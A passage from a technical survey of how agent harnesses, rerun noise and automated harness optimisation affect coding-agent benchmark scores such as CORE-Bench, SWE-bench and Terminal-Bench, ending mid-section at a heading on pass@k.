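CORE-Bench Hard is the best-known example of a harness effect, but part of the improvement in scores came from correcting the benchmark. The test gives an agent a published paper's code and data, and the agent has to run the code and report particular results. The researcher Nicholas Carlini submitted a harness based on Claude Code. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in this harness than in CORE-Agent, the leaderboard's own specialist harness, especially after the maintainers fixed some grading errors by hand. The announcement, *CORE-Bench is solved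 (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, also mentions both the new harness and the corrections.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 15 of the original tasks and shortcuts in 20, and built a corrected set of 39 tasks. Every harness was then run on the same corrected tasks, so the grading fixes can't explain the differences between harnesses.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Vendor's own harness | OpenCode |
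|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% | 84.6% |

With Opus 4.5, Claude Code now leads CORE-Agent by only three tasks, about one standard error. With Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent leads by three. The Claude models also had reasoning turned on in Claude Code and off in CORE-Agent, so even these small gaps aren't due to the harness alone. GPT-5.4, by contrast, used the same reasoning setting in Codex and CORE-Agent, and the 44-point gap between them is about five standard errors.

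The trajectories show how one harness could work for Opus 4.6 but not for GPT-5.4. In one task, the data links in the CORE-Agent harness pointed to the wrong folder. GPT-5.4 left them broken, searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 found the same kind of broken link, recreated it and solved the task.

CORE-Agent also changed how GPT-5.4 looked for answers. The model read them from images of charts in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex, where it mostly used the program's text output. Across the models, reading charts worked well after the original code had run cleanly, but it gave the right answer only about half the time when agents fell back on it after abandoning the code.

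### When swapping the harness looks like a rerun

None of these comparisons shows how far the scores would have moved if nobody had changed anything. Liu and Han measured this directly. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, repeated many of the runs, and counted the tasks whose outcome flipped between pass and fail. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the median results were:

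| What changed between two runs | Tasks with a different outcome |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a rerun) | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

The choice of files to edit followed the same pattern. On a scale where 1 means two runs edited exactly the same files, the overlap was 0.80 for reruns, 0.79 for harness swaps and 0.74 for model swaps. Overall task scores changed less than the flip rates suggest, because most flips cancelled out. On 445 other tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

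Variation between runs can also look like a harness effect. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. In a study they cite, Bjarnason and colleagues ran the same agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified, and its scores varied by 2.2 to 6 points.

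The flip rate also limits how small an effect a study can detect. If reruns flip a share f of n tasks, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about √(f/n). A reasonably large study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference about 2.8 times that size. If f is 13%, that detectable difference is around 10 percentage points for 100 tasks and 5 for 445. Liu and Han calculate that a study of 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time.

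Some pairings of model and harness did show real differences. With Qwen3.8-27B on the 445 tasks, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, probably because some replies hit the length limit. Claude Code asked the model to continue when this happened, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed. Raising the limit helped, but not by enough to confirm this explanation. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, averaged over two runs. An engineer who knew only that the harnesses were equal on average could therefore have picked a much worse one for their model.

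### Why shares of variance differ so much

Dan and colleagues' results seem to contradict Zhang and colleagues' grid most directly. They ran GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling in mini-SWE-agent, PI and OpenCode on the 642 tasks of the revised SWE-Bench Pro. The task explained 31.7% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.65%, the harness 0.29% and the interaction 0.36%. The remaining 65% was variation from run to run on particular tasks.

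But this is the variance of single outcomes, each a success or a failure, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured the variance of average scores. Averaging over 100 tasks removes nearly all of the variation between tasks and between runs, which makes the remaining sources of variation look more important.

Suppose one model solves 50% of tasks in one harness and 60% in another. The harness accounts for the whole ten-point difference between the average scores, but for only about 1% of the variance in individual outcomes. At an average success rate of 55%, the variance of one outcome is 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.2475, while the variance between the harness averages is 0.05², or 0.0025.

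Both studies publish enough scores to calculate both measures.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Dan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 58% | 94% |
| Variance of model averages (squared points) | 0.6 | 14.7 |
| Variance of harness averages | 16.7 | 1.6 |
| Variance of the interaction | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Harness share of variance in average scores | 88% | 9% |
| Harness share of variance in single outcomes | 0.7% | 0.3% |

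The 18.48 that Zhang and colleagues report is the sum of the harness and interaction terms. On the measure that Dan and colleagues used, the harness explains less than 1% of the variance in both studies.

The effect of the harness still differed between the two grids. The standard deviation of the harness averages was 4.1 points in one and 1.3 in the other. The shares of variance in average scores exaggerate this difference because they also depend on the models. Inkling was much weaker than GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which raised the variance between models and shrank the harness's share. A difference in points between two named harnesses is easier to interpret than a share of variance.

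### What makes a harness matter more

The harness had a smaller effect in SWE-Bench Pro V2 partly because the tasks were nearly saturated. GLM-5.3 solved between 95.6% and 96.6% in every harness, which leaves little room for a better harness to raise the score. Kimi K3 solved 96.0% in PI, only 1.7 points below its result in its best harness, but on Terminal-Bench 4, Li and colleagues recorded 11% for it in PI and 29% in openJiuwen. Saturation can't be the whole explanation, because on the 51 hardest tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, GLM-5.3 still solved 43 or 44 in every harness, while Inkling solved 21 in PI and 32 in OpenCode.

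Weak baselines, by contrast, make the harness's effect look larger. The generalist harness on the leaderboard and the minimal one in the grid both left a lot of room for improvement, as did the bare adapter that limited OpenClaw to 19%. Comparisons between finished products tend to show smaller differences. But a small harness isn't necessarily weak, since mini-SWE-agent matched Claude Code on average.

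*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three off-the-shelf harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 scored 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. Fifty tasks are too few to establish that the harness has a small effect, though others often cite the study as evidence that it does. The 95% interval for MiniMax's 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points, and Qwen's 2-point gap could be as large as 12.

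How close a run comes to filling the context window also matters. The rule for shortening old tool results, for example, helped a lot in a small window and not at all in a large one. In Liu and Han's experiments, Qwen3.8-27B overflowed its window on 11 of the 45 hardest tasks when it ran in mini-SWE-agent, which has no compaction. Claude Code and OpenCode lost at most one run this way. But the model also failed most of those 11 tasks in the other harnesses.

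Small models seem to be the most sensitive to a change of harness. In *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses*, Zarzycki (2026) ran four compact open models in five harnesses on 413 software repairs. These are the results for two of the harnesses.

| Model | Solved in Codex | Solved in mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 61 | 63 |
| Nemotron Nano 30B | 14 | 89 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66 | 2 |
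| Gemma 4 26B | 66 | 94 |
| Average | 52 | 62 |

The averages differ by only 2.5% of the tasks, but Nemotron gained 75 solutions from the change in harness and gpt-oss-20b lost 64. Reporting only the averages would make the choice of harness seem hardly to matter.

Many of the failures had little to do with programming. mini-SWE-agent accepts a command only in the visible part of the model's reply, and gpt-oss-20b sometimes wrote its reasoning but left the visible part empty. Codex's instructions were to edit files with `apply_patch`, even when that tool wasn't on the list of available tools. After the first failed attempt, gpt-oss-20b tried to use the missing tool again in 91.5% of runs, compared with 7.7% for Qwen, which more often switched immediately to another way of editing.

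In a 2025 newsletter post, the research group Epoch AI reported that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, and that weaker models are especially sensitive to such changes. Its tests also indicate that the company hosting an open model can affect the model's score, for example by cutting off replies or returning errors, so a comparison of harnesses should keep the host fixed too. Li and colleagues kept the host fixed by sending every request to the model's own developer.

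An agent can also solve a similar number of repairs in two harnesses without solving the same ones. Qwen solved 100 of 411 repairs in DeepSeek's harness and 101 in SWE-agent, but only 63 were solved in both. The outcome differed on 75 repairs, or 18%. Some of this difference must come from random variation between runs, but we can't tell how much without rerunning each agent.

### A test outside programming

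Nearly all of this evidence comes from command-line work. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested whether agents follow the conduct rules of a simulated retail bank, which is closer to the invoice job. Four open models each handled 156 customer requests in five harnesses. A program scored their actions, counting both forbidden actions and refusals of permitted ones as errors.

| Harness | Correct cases, all models |
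|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline with a prepared case file | 90.5% |
| Ordinary tool loop with the full manual | 88.8% |
| Tool loop that must search for the rules | 87.3% |
| Tool loop with a long customer history | 88.5% |
| Tool loop with a reviewer that approves each action | 92.1% |

The averages span 4.8 points, but individual models varied by 1.9 to 11.5 points. The spread was largest for qwen3.8-flash-next, which scored highest of the four models with the reviewer (93.6% of cases right) and lowest when it had to search for the rules (82.1%). The formal test for an interaction gave p = 0.07, so the evidence that the best harness depends on the model is only suggestive.

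Some errors appeared in every harness. Customers may withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days, and the agents had to work out from the calendar dates whether that period had passed. They handled between 67% and 71% of the withdrawal cases correctly with each harness. Huyut concludes that a harness can't change whether the model can count days. That seems too pessimistic, because a few lines of ordinary code could count the days and give the model the answer. None of the five harnesses included such code. A comparison can only measure differences between the harnesses it includes, so a small spread may mean that they all lack the same useful part.

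### Does the vendor's own harness work best?

A vendor can train its model inside its own harness and adjust each to suit the other. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that this helps explain Claude Code's strong results on CORE-Bench, though they can't show it from their data. This training can also make a model dependent on one harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one harness's trajectories lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while versions without this training varied far less.

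The advantage is inconsistent for the leading commercial models. Li and colleagues compared each vendor's harness with the best of four others on Terminal-Bench 4, TUA-Bench, and ALE-CLI, a set of professional tasks in fields such as finance and science.

| Benchmark | Claude Code, relative to Claude's best alternative | Codex, relative to GPT's best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench (120 tasks) | 3.5 points ahead | 2.7 points behind |
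| ALE-CLI (99 tasks) | 1.1 points ahead | 2.2 points behind |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (63 tasks) | 7.9 points behind | 4.8 points behind |

Most of these gaps are small enough to be noise. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the vendors, because the best of four single runs usually benefits from luck. Liu and Han found similar results with repeated runs. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hardest tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On the easier tasks, Claude Code was about two points ahead, with a plausible range of 0 to 4. DeepSeek's own harness did no better with a DeepSeek model than the other three harnesses did.

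The most consistent pairing Li and colleagues found was Kimi K3 with openJiuwen, a third-party harness. On all three benchmarks, Kimi K3 scored highest in openJiuwen, by 5.6 to 11.1 points over the next best harness. It did better there on 55 tasks and worse on 27, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. One possible reason is that the researchers added a reminder of the remaining time to openJiuwen on two of the benchmarks. But Kimi K3 also scored highest in openJiuwen on the third, ALE-CLI, where there was no reminder.

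Epoch AI suggests using one standard harness to compare models, and using a leading product such as Claude Code to measure a model's best performance. A company choosing an agent could test two or three harnesses on its own tasks, running each at least twice.

### Differences in cost

Harnesses that score alike can cost different amounts to run. Liu and Han found that with GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive of their three harnesses cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. The cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in how many tasks the model solved. With Claude Opus 5.5, the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive harness was only 8%.

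The same model can cost more and score lower in a different harness. In the Terminal-Bench 4 runs by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI, a lean harness, or about $8 per solved task. In DeepSeek Harness, it cost $19.94 per task, or about $38 per solved task. It made more than four times as many model calls there and solved five fewer tasks. PI was poor value with Claude Opus 5, though, which cost $20.28 per task, or about $67 per solved task.

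Vats and Golev report the most widely quoted gap, a 40-fold difference in tokens. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's count was about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode's was about 1.15 million. Goose reports only a total, which probably leaves out some of the repeated text. Its figure comes to roughly 13,500 tokens per run, or 750 for each of 18 turns, although the model normally processes the whole conversation again on every turn. mini-SWE-agent's fixed instructions alone take 800 tokens. Vats and Golev also list differences in token accounting as a likely contributor to the gap. OpenCode and OpenHands both report their input and output in full, and the gap between them was 1.4-fold with one model and 1.8-fold with the other.

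Some reported differences between harnesses also involve a change of model. Kapoor and colleagues cite two agents that scored within two points of each other on a web benchmark, though one cost nine times as much as the other. The cheaper agent used GPT-5 and the more expensive one used Claude Sonnet 4, so the difference in cost can't be attributed to the harness alone. The leaderboard's costs for CORE-Bench Hard also leave out the discount for cached text, which makes up a large part of what the model reads in most harnesses.

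## How far has redesigning the harness raised the score of a fixed model?

Comparing finished harnesses shows how much existing products differ. It doesn't show how much an engineer could gain by improving one harness for one model, which is the aim of harness optimisation. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, state the problem as choosing the harness H that maximises

J(M, H) = E[r(τ, x)]

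while the model M keeps the same weights. In this formula, x is a task of the kind the agent will face, τ is the trajectory that M produces on it in harness H, and r is the score for that trajectory, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. E stands for the average over tasks and over the model's randomness.

Nobody can measure J directly, because it covers every task the agent might meet. Developers estimate it on a benchmark and keep the harness with the highest estimate. If they also report that estimate as the result, it will tend to be too high, because the chosen harness may suit those particular tasks and luck probably raised its score.

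### Gains made by hand

LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, has published one of the most widely quoted gains. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes how the company raised its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% with GPT-5.2-Codex. The agent solved about 12 more of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The post gives no number of reruns. If reruns flipped 13% of outcomes, as they did on the hardest tasks Liu and Han tested, the 13.7-point gain would be more than three standard deviations, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

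Trivedy's team used agents to read the trajectories and look for recurring errors. In the most common one, the model wrote a solution, reread its code, decided it looked fine and stopped. The new system prompt told the model to plan, build, run tests and compare the results with the request. The team also added middleware, code that runs before or after a model or tool call. One piece listed the available folders and programs at the start, and others sent the model a warning when time was short or when it had edited the same file many times. Another sent a reminder to check its work when the model tried to finish.

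Trivedy didn't test these changes one at a time, so the post can't show which ones helped. Li and colleagues found that a similar reminder in openJiuwen did not determine the outcome of any matched pair they read.

The team also changed how much the model reasoned. With the highest reasoning setting throughout, the agent scored 53.9% because it ran out of time on many tasks. With the next setting down, it scored 63.6%. It scored 66.5% when it used the highest setting for planning and final checks and the lower one for the work in between. The model's weights stayed fixed, but part of the gain may come from better use of its reasoning time.

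Zhang and colleagues list a more dramatic case, with weaker evidence, in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. Cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 reportedly raised its success rate from 80% to 100%, but they give no sample size. The agent, d0, is an internal data analyst at the web company Vercel, whose engineers removed almost all of its tools and let it query the company's data warehouse directly. Five test questions could produce both percentages, with four right answers before the change and five after. An agent that still had an 80% chance on each question would get all five right about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 33%). Without the number of questions, the figures are only anecdotal evidence from one agent.

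### Meta-Harness

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, handed the engineer's work to a coding agent. This agent, called the proposer, was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. The search works as follows:

1. A program runs a few existing harnesses on a set of search tasks. It saves the source code, scores and trajectories of each harness in a folder.
2. The proposer looks through the folders with ordinary commands such as `grep`, which finds text in files. In the most demanding setting it read a median of 82 files per round.
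3. The proposer forms a view of why earlier harnesses failed and writes one or more new ones, each a single Python file.
4. The program discards any harness that doesn't fit the required interface, runs the others on the search tasks, and saves the results for the next round.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the program returns the harnesses with the best trade-offs, for example between accuracy and the amount of text in the context window.

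A typical search tries about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, far more than the proposer can read at once, so it has to select which parts to read.

The proposer found much better harnesses when it could read the raw trajectories. In text classification, its best harness scored 56.7% on the search tasks with access to them, 41.3% with only code and scores, and 38.7% with code, scores and model-written summaries. The summaries seem to have lost the details that explain a failure, much as compaction can lose a user's instructions.

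In the Terminal-Bench 2 search, the first two candidates each combined a structural fix with a rewritten prompt, and both scored worse than the starting harness. To test whether the prompt was hiding the effect of the fixes, the proposer tried the fixes alone. After more setbacks, it tried a safer change that only added to the existing harness, and this became the best candidate of the run.

| Tasks | Model | Comparison | Meta-Harness | Separate tasks for the final test? |
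|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification, three datasets | GPT-OSS-120B | 40.9% (ACE, a hand-designed harness) | 48.6% | Yes |
| 200 olympiad mathematics problems | Average of five models | 38.1% (a standard retrieval method) | 38.8% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 2, 89 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% (Terminus-KIRA, hand-built) | 76.4% | No |
| Terminal-Bench 2, 89 tasks | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.5% (Goose) | 37.6% | No |

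The gain in text classification is the most convincing, though it came mainly from a legal dataset, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. On a chemistry dataset, accuracy fell from 16% to 14%. In mathematics, the harness retrieves solved problems for the model to consult. Scores were 4.7 points higher with these problems than without them, but existing retrieval methods achieved most of that gain. The gain for Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench is about one and a half tasks out of 89. Lee and colleagues defend using the same tasks for the search and the final score, arguing that the benchmark is small and other teams tune for it too. They also checked the harness code for task-specific text, which would catch a copied answer but not a general rule that happens to help on those tasks.

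### Self-Harness

Meta-Harness lets a strong outside agent rewrite the whole harness. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang and colleagues have the model improve its own harness through small edits. Their program labels each failed run with the reason the verifier rejected it, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and the general mechanism behind that behaviour. It then groups runs that share all three labels, so two runs that timed out may go into different groups if one kept repeating a command and the other never stopped exploring.

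The model reads a summary of the largest groups and proposes several different edits. Each edit must address one mechanism and leave unrelated parts of the harness alone. On one task, for example, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B created the required file, failed several times to edit it, deleted it and stopped. One edit adds a message, shown after a tool error, telling the model to create any missing file immediately. With the edited harness, the model rebuilt the file, tested it and left it in place.

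The program accepts or rejects the edits using two sets of tasks. The model receives information about its failures on the "held-in" set but none about the "held-out" set. An edit passes if the number of successes rises on at least one set and falls on neither. This filter is loose enough that an edit with no effect would pass roughly 25% to 30% of the time, because chance is about as likely to raise the count on each set as to lower it.

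Zhang and colleagues tested three models, with two attempts at each task.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (64 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | AppWorld (180 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2% → 53.9% | 46.0% → 52.5% | 48.6% → 58.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0% → 36.7% | 19.5% → 41.5% | 22.5% → 52.2% |
| GLM-5 | 46.1% → 57.0% | 52.0% → 55.5% | 44.4% → 85.0% |

Scores rose on the held-out tasks in all nine cases, but those tasks also helped decide which edits were kept, which weakens the evidence. The smallest gain, GLM-5's 3.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, is seven more successes in 200 attempts and could easily be luck. GLM-5's gain of 40.6 points on AppWorld is too large to be luck. The edits there dealt with retrieving all of an app's data and reporting completion correctly, which suggests that the starting harness lacked some basics. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately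 kept it minimal, with a short prompt and tools for files and commands, so the table doesn't show what the method would add to a mature product.

### From 69.7% to 77.0%

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known result from automated search. The search started from a harness with a single command-line tool. GPT-5.4, set to high reasoning, did the tasks, analysed the trajectories and edited the harness. For each edit, it had to predict which tasks the change would fix and which it might break. The next round tested these predictions, and the program undid edits that had not worked.

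About 34% of the predicted fixes came true, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. Predictions of damage were much less useful, with 12% coming true compared with 5.6% for random guesses. An automated editor that can't reliably predict what its changes will break needs thorough tests after each change.

The figures of 69.7% and 77.0% come from 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks and one search of ten rounds, which took about 32 hours. The 7.3-point gain equals about six and a half tasks. Lin and colleagues ran each task at least twice per round, but they picked the best round by its score on the same tasks. If all ten harnesses were equally good and reruns flipped 13% of outcomes, the highest of the ten scores, with two runs per task, would be about 3 points above the true value on average. Luck in the selection could explain some of the gain, though probably not all.

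Lin and colleagues also added parts of the final harness to the original one at a time.

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% |
| With the new memory only | 75.3% |
| With the new tools only | 73.0% |
| With the new middleware only | 71.9% |
| With the new system prompt only | 67.4% |
| All changes | 77.0% |

The full harness gained only 7.3 points, although the separate gains from its three helpful parts add up to 11.1. Several parts made the agent recheck its work before finishing, so together they used up turns on repeated checks. The memory, which raised the score most on its own, consists of 12 lessons from earlier runs. Some are narrow, such as how to cancel queued work above a limit, and may help mainly on the tasks that produced them.

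Results on another benchmark support that suspicion. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the new harness scored 75.6% and the original 75.2%, a difference of two tasks, though the new one used 12% fewer tokens. The new harness also raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5 to 10 points, but those tests used the same 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, so they don't measure how well it works on new tasks.

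### Would retrying have done as well?

A search for a better harness runs the agent on each task many times, and the same runs could go to retries instead. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared the two in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), with the same budget of five runs per task. They used the method of Lin and colleagues on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The scores below are averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

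| How the agent uses five runs per task | Score without access to the tests | Tasks solved at least once, with access to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Improving one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Improving a separate harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

A single attempt with the original harness scored about 68%. Without the tests, the model had to choose the best of its five independent attempts itself and still gained 4 points, while the shared harness gained nothing. With the tests, the shared harness's best version scored 69.7% on a single attempt, so most of the rise to 79.0% came from having several tries.

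This comparison slightly understates the value of harness optimisation, because retrying takes five runs for every future job, while a company pays for a better harness once. The more important question is whether the improved harness works on tasks that weren't used in the search.

Wang and colleagues therefore split the benchmark. They used 45 tasks to improve the harness, 10 to choose the best version, and the remaining 34 to test it. The average score was 63.2% with both the original harness and the new one. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

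However, the test was small and could have missed a real gain of 3 or 4 points. With 34 tasks, two runs and three models, rerun noise alone gives the average difference a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Ten tasks are also very few for choosing between harnesses. Wang and colleagues also changed the original experiment by running a shorter search than Lin's team and switching off a component that gathers ideas from public coding agents.

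A result on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repairs 28 tasks from the previous version, casts further doubt on the 77.0%. GPT-5.4 scored between 75% and 76% on the repaired version with the original harness. Other settings may have differed, but repairing the benchmark may have raised the score almost as much as ten rounds of search did.

### Gains on separate test tasks

Some searches do produce gains on separate test tasks. Kim and colleagues reran Meta-Harness with a newer proposer, Claude Opus 5, and the resulting harness raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B by 25 points on 100 unseen cases from the legal dataset. The search had used other cases from the same dataset, so it could tailor the harness to the task's format and conventions.

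When Kim and colleagues moved the harness to three new datasets, it gave small gains on two of them and none on Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' questions labeled by purpose. The harness chose its prompt based on the number and average length of the possible labels. For Banking77, it chose a prompt that allowed several labels separated by semicolons. That format suits criminal cases with several charges, but Banking77 accepts only one label per question. The model answered one question with `order_physical_card; country_support`, and the grader rejected the answer although it contained the right label.

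Changing the format of answers can also raise a score. HotpotQA is usually graded by exact match, so "Marcy Playground was formed first" counts as wrong when the expected answer is "Marcy Playground". Under that rule, Qwen3-32B scored below the much smaller Qwen3-8B, and a harness could raise a model's score considerably just by shortening its answers. Kim and colleagues switched to a grader that accepts correct answers inside longer sentences, which makes their remaining gains more credible.

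They also ran two separate searches on each benchmark, HotpotQA and AppWorld, to see whether the gains would repeat. On HotpotQA, both resulting harnesses lifted Qwen3-8B above Qwen3-32B on single attempts. On AppWorld, both brought GPT-OSS-120B's score at medium reasoning close to its score at high reasoning. Two searches per benchmark is a small sample, but success in both makes luck a less likely explanation.

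### Improving the harness during the task

Harness changes helped most when Wang and colleagues let the agent keep making them while it worked. They tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the agent must discover. The score compares how many actions the agent and a human take. The control agent could revise its approach but not its harness, and both agents were given 2,000 actions.

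On 25 games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with the fixed harness and 77.5 when it could write its own notes, skills and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1 to 38.2. When the models could write only notes, they scored 59.3 and 25.9 respectively, so the new tools and skills accounted for much of the gain. The models wrote tools such as `frame_diff`, which helped them understand how the game worked.

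On five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, scores rose less, from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. Here the agents started from Claude Code and Codex, which their makers had already tuned heavily.

Wang and colleagues suggest that games suit the method because they are unfamiliar, leave room for improvement and give frequent feedback. Terminal-Bench may offer less to gain, since a command line and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve. Each game got its own harness, so the results don't show that a search can find one that works everywhere. These harnesses are more like the scripts an engineer writes during a job. The invoice agent could write a similar script to handle a supplier's unusual file format, provided it had a reliable way to check the result.

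### Thirty-five releases without a clear gain

All of these projects kept changes that raised a benchmark score, but most harness development works differently. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of ordinary development on scores by testing 35 consecutive stable releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding harness, with the same copy of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. Each release attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, for 3,500 runs in total.

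The success rate did not improve by a statistically significant amount across the releases, and some early versions did better than later ones. The later versions used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Releases with many new features tended to solve more tasks but cost more to run. Changes to context handling, and to the code that communicates with the model, were most often associated with worse results.

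The project's automated tests missed every decline in quality that Ben Sghaier and colleagues documented. Those tests check whether the code works, but the declines show up only when a model uses the harness on real tasks. Running a full benchmark before each release would catch more problems but would be expensive for a project that publishes about ten releases a week.

The study covers one harness, one model and one kind of task. Many releases may have improved security or convenience, which SWE-bench doesn't measure. Each run also had a ten-minute limit, which may have lowered later versions' scores if their extra tool calls took longer. Even so, users can't assume that a newer harness will solve more tasks with the same model. A company could test each update on a small set of its own jobs and keep the old version if the new one does worse.

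### Expressing a gain as training compute

Percentage points are hard to compare across benchmarks. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, for improvements made after a model's initial training. It is the factor by which developers would have to increase the model's training compute to get the same rise in score. Suppose a new harness raises a model's score from 50% to 60%, and a model trained with five times the compute scores 60% in the old harness. The new harness then has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

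Kim and colleagues' comparisons with larger models come close to this measure, although they didn't estimate training compute. Qwen3-32B has four times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, so training it on the same amount of text would have taken about four times the compute. By that rough estimate, the HotpotQA harnesses raised scores on single attempts more than a fourfold increase in training compute would have.

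The same harness can help more on some tasks than on others. In text classification, GPT-OSS-20B with the improved harness scored 16 points higher than GPT-OSS-120B on legal cases and was nearly level with it on diagnosing diseases, but scored lower on chemistry. A compute-equivalent gain measured on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the same harness's gain on another.

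## Does a better harness make new tasks solvable, or only make success more frequent?

A new harness can raise an agent's score by making it succeed more often at tasks it already solved sometimes (elicitation) or by letting it solve tasks it had never solved (expansion). Suppose an agent solves one task half the time and never solves a second, so its pass@1 across the two is 25%. One new harness raises the first task to 100% and leaves the second at zero. Another leaves the first at 50% and raises the second to 50%. Both bring pass@1 to 50%, but only the second harness makes a new task solvable.

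A company that runs each job once may not care whether a better harness made new tasks solvable or only made success more frequent. The difference matters more when an agent can retry, or when researchers train a model on an agent's own successes. Kim and colleagues point out that even rare successes on previously unsolved tasks can be used for further search or training.

### What a pass@k curve shows

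Pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, helps to distinguish making new tasks solvable from making success more frequent. Suppose agent A solves 50 of 100 tasks every time and never solves the rest. Agent B has a 30% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 tasks and never solves the other 20.

| Attempts (k) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 24% |
| 2 | 50% | 41% |
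| 3 | 50% | 53% |
| 10 | 50% | 78% |

Agent A solves twice as many tasks as agent B in one attempt, but B has solved more by the third. If a new harness only makes success more frequent, its lead over the old one shrinks towards zero as the number of attempts, k, grows. If it also makes new tasks solvable and the old ones stay solvable, part of the lead remains.

The test became prominent in a debate about reinforcement learning, in which developers reward models for answers that a program can check. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better at small k, but the original models overtook them at large k. On one set of mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter original model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded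 that the training had made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones.

A large k also gives a model many chances to guess. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's rare correct answers on one mathematics set, and found at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 questions. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposed a stricter measure, which counts a correct answer only if another model approves the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested that measure by inserting errors into solutions, and concluded that it must give nearly the same result as ordinary pass@k wherever most answers are right. In the same paper, raising the token budget changed pass@64 by more than 50 points. A pass@k curve therefore depends on the limits placed on the model, many of which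 the harness sets.

The number of attempts also limits what experiments can show. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's capability boundary as the set of problems it can solve at least once with unlimited attempts, but experiments must stop after a finite number, often 64 or 128. An agent with a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts, so a task that looks newly solvable may already have been solvable.

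### A small model overtakes a large one, then falls behind

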